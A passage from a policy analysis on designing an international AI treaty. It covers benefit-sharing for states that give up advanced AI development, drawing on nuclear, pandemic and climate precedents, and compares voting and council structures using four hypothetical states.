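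The NPT turned the offer into a right. Article IV recognises the "inalienable right" of every Party to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as it keeps its promises about weapons, and commits Parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. This was a large part of the bargain for the states that renounced the bomb. But Article IV does not specify how much anyone has to supply, or whether the right covers the most sensitive equipment. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and enriching it for a power station is roughly three-quarters of the work of making it weapons-grade. Iran has defended its enrichment plants under Article IV for more than twenty years, while American governments have read the article more narrowly.

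India's case showed early on that a promise of peaceful use could guarantee little. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, CIRUS, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but Canada obtained no right to inspect it. A reactor of that size can make enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Indian engineers built a plant nearby to separate the plutonium from the used fuel, and on 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing that plutonium beneath the Rajasthan desert.

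India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise. The claim had some basis, since American and Soviet engineers had been studying how to dig canals and release natural gas with nuclear explosions, and Article V of the NPT promises non-nuclear Parties a share in any benefits. But the device could have destroyed a city, whatever India intended. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict their sales. Those restrictions also affected countries that had joined and obeyed the NPT, and some of them saw this as a breach of Article IV.

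### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

One case proves little about the average recipient, but "Spreading Temptation" (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that governments signed between 1950 and 2000. States that had received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire weapons, particularly if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian projects leave a country with trained staff, materials and confidence, so building a bomb looks cheaper when a crisis comes.

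Critics objected that the desire for a bomb might come first, because a government that already wants one has reason to ask for a reactor. Fuhrmann tried to correct for this statistically and still found an effect, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Matthew Kroenig argued that the type of help matters most. The strongest effect in his data came from what he calls sensitive assistance, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely than others to seek or obtain weapons. He suggested that such programmes attract foreign scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

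These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Fuhrmann counted nearly every kind of agreement, Kroenig counted a small group of dangerous transfers, and Miller counted power programmes. They leave open how much ordinary civilian help matters, and a treaty on existential risk has to account for even a small effect. If such help raised a state's chance of starting a weapons programme from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent a year, nearly every recipient would stay peaceful, and a researcher with a few dozen cases might not detect the change. But among 100 recipients over thirty years, the expected number of new programmes would rise from three to nine.

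### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

In pandemic talks, poorer states hold pathogen samples that richer states need. Halabi and Gostin, in *The New WHO Pandemic Treaty and Global Health Governance*, expect most new samples to come from biodiverse countries near the equator, such as Brazil, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies in the United States, Europe and Japan are best placed to turn those samples into profitable products.

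Indonesia tried to use this advantage in 2007. It stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian sample to develop a vaccine, with no assurance that Indonesians would get it. The dispute led to the 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which companies that use WHO's influenza network are supposed to pay half its running costs and set aside products for a future pandemic. Halabi and Gostin report that WHO has struggled to collect the money because companies often dispute how much they owe. There has been no influenza pandemic since the framework was adopted, so it is not yet known whether companies will deliver the products they promised.

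That framework did not cover Covid-19. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of vaccine, while rich countries were already giving third doses. South Africa reported the omicron variant promptly that November, and within days other governments had banned flights from southern Africa. After this, a health minister could reasonably doubt whether a country gains by sharing quickly.

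WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Article 12 sets up a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), in which countries supply samples and genetic data and receive a share of what companies make from them. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer is to offer WHO 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them. It must donate at least 10 per cent of its production, and WHO can buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices.

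Suppose manufacturers in the four invented states produce a billion courses of vaccine in the first six months of a pandemic. WHO would receive up to 200 million of them, at least 100 million free. If it sent all 200 million to C and D, which have 600 million people, one person in three would be covered. A and B have 400 million people and could buy the other 800 million courses, or two per person. C and D would do much better than poor countries did in 2021, but access would be far from equal.

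The percentages also bind only manufacturers that take part, and the agreement leaves most of the terms for taking part to an annex that governments have not finished. According to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, developed countries have pressed for rapid sharing of samples and data, in some versions with anonymous users, and have resisted making every user sign an enforceable standard contract with WHO. Developing countries reply that they would hand over their data with no guarantee of receiving anything made from it. The two sides also disagree about how much to set aside in lesser emergencies, licences that would let other factories make the products, and payments linked to companies' revenue.

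Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that when talks resumed in September 2026, almost every regional group that spoke asked for contracts. The European Union's chief negotiator had described this as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, answered that it was normal to want to know what each side had agreed to. The African states favour a federated system, in which regional centres keep control of the data and manufacturers must sign a contract before seeing any.

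The richer states are right that speed matters, because a week of paperwork during an outbreak can lead to many deaths, and a company that dislikes the terms may look for its data elsewhere. But most of the paperwork could be finished in advance, since a standard contract is the same for every pathogen. The providers are also in a weaker position once an outbreak begins, because a genetic sequence is a file that they can't take back if the vaccines never arrive.

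Anonymous access would also be a security risk. In 2017 a Canadian team showed that it had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. Anyone with the skill can misuse a published sequence in a similar way, so the register of users that developing countries want for fairness would also help investigators and probably make access safer.

Governments can't sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until they finish the annex (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). They missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026, and gave themselves another year. The September round was calm but ended without consensus. Delegates were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully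 with PABS negotiations* (2026). Its publisher, the Third World Network, sympathises with the developing countries. After another round in November, the member states again promised to have the annex ready for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even then, the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026.

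Postponing the hardest question probably saved the agreement in 2025, but as a result no manufacturer is yet obliged to supply any doses. An AI treaty could not wait two years for its benefits annex if the danger was close. If the ban took effect first, though, C would lose most of its power to bargain over the benefits. The treaty could solve this with a default package of benefits that starts on the same day as the ban and lasts until the Parties agree on another.

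### Six benefits in order of danger

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) groups what states could share into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. Drafters of a treaty on existential risk also need to know how much dangerous capability each benefit transfers. The table starts with the safest benefits.

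| Benefit | Dangerous capability it transfers | Can the giver stop it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Almost none, if chip sales are under control | Yes, before the next payment |
| Finished services, such as weather forecasts or reading X-rays | Very little, as users see only results | Yes, at once |
| Supervised access to a model | Some, as users could seek help with attacks or train a copy on its answers | Yes, at once |
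| Chips | A lot, unless inspectors monitor them | Only by seizing or disabling them |
| Model weights | Everything the model can do, without its safeguards if the user removes them | No |
| Training methods | The ability to build new and stronger models | No |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Whether weights are more dangerous than chips depends on whether the treaty provides for inspections. A large stock of chips would be more dangerous without inspections, because its owner could train a more powerful model than any that exists. Inspections make chips easier to control than weights, because chips stay in a building that inspectors can visit. Training methods come last because a method that makes training cheaper weakens the limits in every country, which is why the research ban is a core duty.

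Participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A pool of 1,000 H100 chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, it could reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, so it would have to be a monitored site. D's universities could have guaranteed hours on the chips without owning any, and could train models for local languages or crops while the agency checked what the pool was computing.

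D's government might find this insulting. At the same summit, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Dennis and colleagues also list technological self-determination among the reasons for sharing. A country whose hospitals depend on a service in A is exposed to A's prices and politics. Weights and methods would make D independent because nobody could take them back, but the safest benefits are also the easiest to withdraw. A treaty that withholds weights and methods must therefore make the safer benefits much harder to withdraw than they are now.

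### What the drafts and the UN have offered

Andrea Miotti's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has one sentence on benefits, in Article VII. The Parties promise to work in good faith towards distributing benefits globally, but the article sets no amounts or dates and makes no body responsible for distribution. The promise closely resembles the NPT's promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and Miotti acknowledges borrowing from the NPT. A state like C could wait decades for its share without being able to show that anyone had broken Article VII.

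The word "globally" suggests that people outside the treaty should benefit too, which fits a claim of justice. The two MIRI drafts instead limit access to Parties, treating it as an inducement. That gives C a reason to join, but much of what C would want, such as chip-making equipment and the use of other Parties' models, still depends on others' consent.

Outside the treaty drafts, the main proposal is a UN fund to help developing countries with computing power, data and skills. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a UN speech that he would consult governments and possible funders about it. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called for $3 billion (UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026)). Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* later reported that he would soon present recommendations for the fund. On 23 November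 he still described it as a proposal (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). No government is publicly known to have pledged money to it, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

A related network for training and cooperation has made more progress, with 27 centres in five regions. But $3 billion would come to about 50 cents for each person in the developing world, and as a single payment to C it would cover 1.5 per cent of one year's forgone growth. The fund would also be voluntary. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists options including results-based grants and bonds that would raise money early against donors' future pledges. The grants would favour C over D, because C has the staff to produce results. The bonds would raise nothing until donors had made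 pledges.

The fund requires no restraint from developing countries in return, so the case for it rests on justice. That is a respectable reason to have the fund, but it would not replace what C would want in exchange for a ban.

### Access to markets as a benefit

A treaty can also offer trade, which costs the members little and need not transfer any AI capability. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would set minimum standards for how governments oversee AI and certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies. Member states would refuse imports whose production involved AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and would not export AI chips or other specialised inputs to such a jurisdiction. This would give each government a commercial reason to supervise its own developers.

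French President Emmanuel Macron similarly said in a video message to the Barbados summit that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Accepting principles is much easier than passing an inspection, so his condition would deter fewer careless governments than certification would.

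There is evidence from financial regulation that such lists can hurt the countries on them. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for Trager and colleagues' proposal, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. It imposes no formal sanctions on these countries, but banks and investors become wary of them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in an IMF working paper (2021) that a listed country's capital inflows fall by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. For D that would be $7.6 billion, 76 times the cost of its licensing office.

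Pressure of that size would certainly get D's attention, but D might fail certification and lose trade only because it is too poor to have inspectors. D should therefore receive provisional certification from the day it admits the agency's temporary staff, and keep it for as long as they have full access. A threat by B and C to cut off trade with A would not be very credible because, as with sanctions, they would also harm themselves. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an uncertified AI system had helped to design an imported engine. The export half of the plan is easier to enforce, because few firms make the chips.

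### When the benefits do not arrive

The strongest objection to every offer of this kind is that restraint starts at once and the benefits come later, if they come. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide developing ones with $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. By the OECD's count they reached that sum in 2022, two years late, and critics say the count includes loans at full value. In 2021 the international vaccine programme COVAX was relying on a factory in India when the Indian government restricted exports to deal with its own epidemic. COVAX delivered fewer than one billion of the two billion doses it had planned for that year.

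North Korea is the most alarming example. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze the reactor and the plant that produced its plutonium. In return, an American-led group was to build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, the first by about 2003, and to deliver 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime. The oil often came late, partly because Congress was reluctant to pay. Work on the reactors was years behind when, in 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The oil deliveries stopped that November. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

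North Korea was almost certainly cheating, so prompt deliveries might not have saved the deal. The freeze at the plutonium site did hold for eight years, which was valuable. But each side could point to the other's failure, and when the deal collapsed, the freeze ended too. A treaty on existential risk needs remedies for broken promises that leave the ban in force.

One remedy is to fix the amount as a percentage of GDP, which inflation does not erode as it would a sum in dollars. If A and B each owed 0.1 per cent, they would pay $20 billion and $6 billion a year. Dividing this equally among the people of C and D would give each person about $43. D would receive $4.3 billion, or 4.3 per cent of its GDP, which could transform its public services. C would receive $21.7 billion, about a ninth of the growth it may have forgone after ten years. Dividing the money in proportion to forgone growth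 would send nearly all of it to C, so the Parties have to agree on why they are sharing before they can write the formula.

Fixing the amount achieves little if A's legislature has to approve each payment. The treaty could instead make payments automatic. A would pay two years' benefits in advance to a trustee, who would transfer C's share each quarter unless inspectors had found C in breach. Or the money could come from a levy that never passes through a national budget. The Kyoto Protocol's Adaptation Fund received 2 per cent of the credits from one of the protocol's carbon markets, so it did not depend on donors for income until the price of credits collapsed. If A, B and C replaced a quarter of their 10 million chips each year, a 2 per cent levy on those sales would raise about $1.6 billion a year, little more than a third of D's $4.3 billion. Covering D's share alone would take a levy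 of about 5.5 per cent.

Services need a different safeguard. A could place a copy of a tested older model in a monitored data centre in B, under shared custody, with instructions to keep D's medical service running if A cut it off. The copy would give thieves another target, so this makes sense only for models that would do limited harm if stolen.

Suspension is the hardest remedy to design. Under general treaty law, a serious breach by one Party can entitle others to suspend their duties. If A withheld C's money, C might claim the right to exceed the training limit, and a financial dispute would endanger everyone. Health ministers face a milder version of this choice when their country receives no vaccines. They would be tempted to withhold its next samples, as Indonesia did, but the delay could harm their own people too. It would be wiser to bar the company that broke its contract from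 using the system.

The treaty should therefore exclude core duties from suspension and give C something else to withhold. C could stop its own payments to the agency, but these are small. It could also refuse to consent to any loosening of the ban, but that matters only near the end. Chips would give C more leverage. If the Parties limit world production to replacements and modest growth, A's data centres will shrink whenever it does not receive its share of new chips, because chips wear out in a few years. The treaty could reduce A's allocation by an amount set in advance for each quarter in which it fails to pay. A would lose far more than it had saved by withholding payment, and the world would be slightly safer while the dispute lasted. But the rule would work only if A could not block the reduction.

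## Who negotiates and who votes

Most protections for weaker states, like the cut in A's chip supply, fail if A can veto them. They therefore depend on who writes the treaty and who votes once it is in force.

### The two MIRI councils

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the book draft) gives each Party one vote in a conference of all Parties that meets at least once a year. The conference sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the executive council's fifteen members for two-year terms. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats.

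The council in the report draft begins with only the United States and China and decides by consensus. It may let other Parties join debates and see sensitive information, but they get no vote. Scher and colleagues start with two members because they think the agreement can respond faster if fewer states have to approve a change. They also argue that no agreement would be viable without these two powers, so its rules should reflect their influence. They expect the council may later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, and leave the choice to negotiation.

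The table shows who decides what. The founders are the United States and China.

| Decision | Book draft | Report draft |
|---|---|---|
| Order a surprise inspection | 8 of 15 council members | Both founders |
| Keep an emergency cut in the training limit beyond 30 days | Majority of the council members voting | Both founders |
| Approve a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | Inspectors from both founders, in writing |
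| Adopt the budget | Conference, one vote per Party | Both founders |
| Take up an amendment | One-third of the Parties | The council |
| Adopt an amendment | All Parties, with no vote against | Both founders |

For the four invented states, suppose that the treaty has 150 Parties, that A holds a permanent seat under the book draft, and that A and a rival power outside the example are the two founders under the report draft. Under the report draft, A can block every decision in the table but needs its rival's agreement to start anything. B, C and D can request inspections and recommend amendments but cannot block any decision. A university in C that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need signatures from the inspectors of two foreign powers. If C later gained a council seat, it could block as much as A.

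Under the book draft, A, B, C and D can each block amendments alone, but nothing else. A needs the votes of seven other council members to order an inspection. B, C and D must be elected to the council before they can vote on one. If the ten elected seats rotated evenly among the 145 states without a permanent seat, each state would serve two years out of every 29, but larger states would probably win more often. More than 50 UN members have never sat on the Security Council.

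D's veto over amendments is also weaker than it looks. If the council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a Party rejects it within 90 days, so D would lose its veto if its foreign ministry didn't read the notice in time.

The UN Security Council's five permanent seats would be hard to justify in an AI treaty. They would go to Britain and France but not to the Netherlands, whose firm ASML builds the machines used to make AI chips. The IAEA's board is chosen more flexibly. Each year the outgoing board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology, so a state can gain a seat as its industry grows. Under a similar rule for AI, the Netherlands would qualify now.

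### Three reasons to give other states a say

The first reason is exposure to the risk. Many political theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests, and a decision to raise the training limit affects the chance that D's 100 million people will die. A's companies could profit from a higher limit while D's people, who did not choose the risk, shared the danger. This weakens any comparison A might draw with airline passengers, who do not vote on how to land the plane but do choose to board, and whose pilot has nothing to gain from a dangerous landing. Exposure entitles D to a hearing and to reasons for each decision, though perhaps not to a vote. Because people bear the risk, not governments, weighting states by exposure would give the greatest weight to C, which has half the population.

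States that the rules bind should also help to make them. Under both drafts, non-Parties are presumptively denied AI chips, and Parties may use force against them to stop prohibited work. The rules therefore constrain a state such as D whether or not it signs, so its signature is weak evidence of consent. This weakens the usual reply that a state consents by joining and can otherwise stay out. The argument is a serious objection to the report draft, and it supports giving each state an equal vote, since the same bans apply to all of them.

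The remaining reason is practical. Chesterman (2026) suggests in *Architecture Without an Architect* that the strongest argument for including more countries is that AI governance has to be global to be effective, partly because bad actors can move. This argument favours states that could do the most damage by refusing to cooperate, so C would have considerable influence, while D would have little until dangerous AI became cheap enough to build there.

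Some evidence suggests that people cooperate more under rules they have chosen. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) had students play a game in which each could gain by cheating a partner. Groups voted on whether to penalise cheating, and a computer sometimes overrode the vote. The penalty raised cooperation by about 40 per cent more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. Students in a laboratory are a poor substitute for governments, but a similar effect would help the research ban, which inspectors can monitor only loosely and which depends on the efforts of local officials.

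All three reasons support giving every state a hearing, but they imply different voting weights. A drafter therefore has to compromise between votes weighted by population, equal votes for each state, and votes weighted by power.

### Whether wide votes are too slow

Scher and colleagues are right to worry about speed, because an AI emergency could leave governments only days to act. Both drafts already address this by letting the agency's head lower the limits immediately, before anyone votes. In the book draft, the council then has 24 hours to seek consensus on a technical change before it decides by majority. The full conference deals with slower business, such as budgets and elections.

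Requiring consensus can cause more delay than having many members. Suppose each council member has a 70 per cent chance of supporting a necessary measure, independently of the others. A council of two that requires consensus would pass the measure 49 per cent of the time, while a council of fifteen that requires a simple majority would pass it 95 per cent of the time. If the council in the report draft grew to five members and kept its consensus rule, the chance would fall to 17 per cent, which would give the founders good reason never to admit new members.

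The larger council is also better at rejecting bad proposals. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of supporting a reckless increase in the training limit, the increase passes 9 per cent of the time with two members and 5 per cent with fifteen. These figures hold only if members decide independently. If the fifteen members voted as two disciplined blocs, most of the advantage would disappear.

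A vote among many states can be quick, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention showed in 2018. In late May a group of states asked for a special conference of the members. By the end of June the conference had voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let the convention's inspectors identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. By contrast, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 members and works by consensus, has not produced a treaty since 1996.

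The chemical convention also has a voting rule that would help D. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under such a rule, D could start an inspection of A without any allies. No state has ever used this right, so nobody knows how well it would work against a great power. The MIRI drafts limit surprise inspections to 20 a year in each country. That limit would need to change too, because A's friends could use it up with harmless requests.

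### Weighted votes and double majorities

Populous countries can fairly object to one vote per state. C has five times as many people as D but would have the same vote. In the UN General Assembly, the 129 least populous members could form a two-thirds majority while representing only about 8 per cent of the world's people. This matters most when states vote on how to distribute money or chips. But weighting votes by population alone would give C half the votes of the four states.

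The International Monetary Fund (IMF) weights votes mainly by wealth. Its members share about 5.5 per cent of the votes equally and receive the rest in proportion to their quotas, which depend largely on the size of their economies. The United States has about 16.5 per cent. Because the most important decisions need 85 per cent, it can block them alone.

If the four states used this formula, with GDP in place of quotas, A would have 64.4 per cent of the votes, B 20.3, C 13.7 and D 1.7. A could pass any ordinary decision alone. Either A or B alone could block a decision needing 85 per cent. C and D could block one only by voting together, and then only narrowly, because A and B would have 84.65 per cent between them.

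Weighted votes are also hard to update as economies grow. In 2010 IMF members agreed to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. C could wait years for a share of the votes that matched its economy, because the states that would lose votes have to approve the change.

A double majority protects weaker states better. The ozone fund's Executive Committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the members voting and a majority within each group. When all fourteen vote, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group, so the seven developed countries cannot pass one with the support of only three developing countries.

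The Parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the same principle in 1990 for tightening controls on chemicals already covered by the treaty. The 1987 text had required a two-thirds majority representing at least half of total consumption, which gave a few large consumers a veto. A state that votes against a tighter control must still obey it, so no single government can hold up the others. In practice the Parties have relied on consensus, but governments bargain differently when they know a vote could follow.

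A double majority works only if both groups are large enough. If A and B formed one group and C and D the other, a majority in each would require both its members, so each of the four states would have a veto. An AI treaty might put every state with more than 1 per cent of the world's AI computing in one group and the rest in the other. It could require a double majority to loosen the limits or change how chips and money are divided, and a simple majority to tighten the limits.

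Population can serve as one half of a double majority. Most decisions of the Council of the European Union need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. Among the four invented states, B, C and D could outvote A under this rule, but A, B and D could not outvote C because they have only half the population. C would like this rule, but A would almost certainly refuse to let it govern the supply of chips.

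### A vote without a delegation

On 13 December 2023 the president of the UN climate conference in Dubai declared the main agreement adopted soon after the session opened. Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, the lead negotiator for the Alliance of Small Island States, then told him that the small islands' delegates had not been in the room because they were still working out their joint response. The conference decides by consensus, so in principle they could have held up the text by objecting.

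Having few negotiators limits small states long before the final session. In *A Climate of Injustice* (2007), J. Timmons Roberts and Bradley Parks report that the United States brought 99 delegates to the 2000 climate conference and France brought 58, while many African and small island states had between one and three. If ten groups meet at once, a state with three negotiators misses at least seven of the meetings.

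The size of a delegation can be a misleading measure of a state's capacity to negotiate. Nigeria and China each registered 1,411 people for the Dubai conference, but the Nigerian government said it had paid for only 422 of its delegates. Many of the others came from companies, local governments and campaign groups. A better measure is the number of delegates who can speak for the government, understand the technical annexes and return for the next round.

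Qualified negotiators are especially scarce in AI. Okolo and Raji report that about 13 of the African Union's 55 members had a national AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. They also cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top AI researchers move abroad. D's best-qualified negotiators may therefore be working for companies in A.

Money can influence delegates who do attend. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker estimated in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rises by 59 per cent on average while it holds an elected seat on the Security Council. This suggests that the United States was buying votes, though closer contact with council members could explain some of the increase. The book draft's ten elected seats would attract similar offers. Secret ballots would make it harder for a buyer to check how a delegate voted, but they would also prevent citizens of D from seeing how their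 own government voted.

Several measures have helped small delegations. The Alliance of Small Island States, founded in 1990, lets its members divide up the meetings and speak as a group, and its long campaign helped put the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement. Outside lawyers have advised the alliance since its early years. A fund run by the UN climate secretariat pays travel costs for some delegates from poorer countries. In trade law, the Advisory Centre on WTO Law has represented developing countries since 2001, charging poorer members lower fees. Organisers can also help, at almost no cost, by limiting how many groups meet at the same time.

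An AI agency could pay for permanent teams of negotiators and technical advisers. A team of five for D might cost $1 million a year, including travel. Sixty such teams would add 6 per cent to the agency's $1 billion budget. Each government should choose its own advisers, because a team that A selected might repeat A's views.

### AI diplomacy in late 2026

Most states have had little part in writing existing rules and principles on AI. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important international initiatives, while at least a hundred states belonged to none.

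In the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping. Belize's prime minister warned of dependence on technologies and rules designed elsewhere. Guterres said developing countries should have an equal voice.

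The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke at the Security Council session. Their presence supports Chesterman's point that a few companies make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI. Even with an equal vote, D would have influence over those companies only if A enforced the result.

President Trump told the General Assembly that people were vastly exaggerating the dangers of AI. In November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also said the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management. A government with this position might accept a narrow agreement with China, but it would be very unlikely to accept a conference in which 150 states could outvote it.

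The UN has two new forums, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July. Both are open to experts or governments from every region, but neither can make binding rules, and their mandates exclude military AI. For a state like D, the panel may be more useful, because its assessment of the risks does not come from A's laboratories.

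China presents itself as the developing countries' partner. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. A year later President Xi Jinping offered to help developing countries build AI capacity and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", The Daily Jagran reports. The offer may be sincere and still serve China's interest in winning allies. Before joining such a body, D should check whether it would have a real vote or only a seat at meetings where China had already settled the agenda.

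The United States and China have also arranged bilateral talks. In September they agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and would alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

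After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally, saying that AI should remain under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts and Bessent's statement that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. None of the announced measures limits AI training, and no third country takes part in the talks.

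### A two-power deal that others join later

Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path that begins much like this. The United States and China first issue joint declarations, then exchange confidential information about their most advanced systems. Other countries begin to disclose information in the same format. The two powers lead negotiations on actual limits only after these disclosures. By then, C and D would be joining a system whose founders had already chosen the definitions and reporting rules.

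D could still reasonably support this. Suppose a quick deal between the two powers would cut the world's yearly risk of extinction from 2 to 0.5 per cent, while a treaty that included everyone from the start would take two years longer. Waiting would add about three percentage points of risk, or three million expected deaths in D alone. D would have to value taking part in the negotiations very highly to prefer the delay.

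The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows both the benefit and the danger of having a few states negotiate a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it in about ten days and then opened it to all states. More than 100 had signed by the time it took effect that October. The treaty ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but France and China stayed out and tested there for years afterward.

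But the founders kept a veto over amendments. Under the treaty, one-third of the Parties could demand a conference, and in 1991 they used that right to try to extend the ban to underground tests. The conference voted 74 to 2 to keep working on the proposal, with the United States and Britain against. Their votes were enough to block any amendment. The book draft would likewise let one-third of the Parties open a debate, and a single state could end it.

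A two-power deal would be fair to states that join later only if the founders accepted limits on their own control from the start. The founders should stop their dangerous training and admit inspectors before asking the same of anyone else. Their sole control of the council should end after two years or once 60 states have joined, whichever comes first. The original text should describe the council that comes next. If the founders blocked the change, they would lose their privileges but remain bound by their training limits.

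The new council and conference would then review the interim rules on reporting, inspections and chip supplies. Those rules would lapse unless the two bodies confirmed them, but the training limits would stay in force without confirmation. The agency would take over approval of training runs from the founders' inspectors, so a university in C would no longer need the consent of two foreign governments. During the interim period, an independent panel should review any use of force against other states, because otherwise the founders would be judging their own actions.

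A would probably resist the two-year limit most. But Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between the two powers alone would gain only a couple of years. The founders would soon need other countries' police and customs officers, which gives latecomers bargaining power. C has far more of it than D. If C and D negotiate separately, A could offer C a council seat and ignore D, so D should seek C's commitment to a double majority before either joins.
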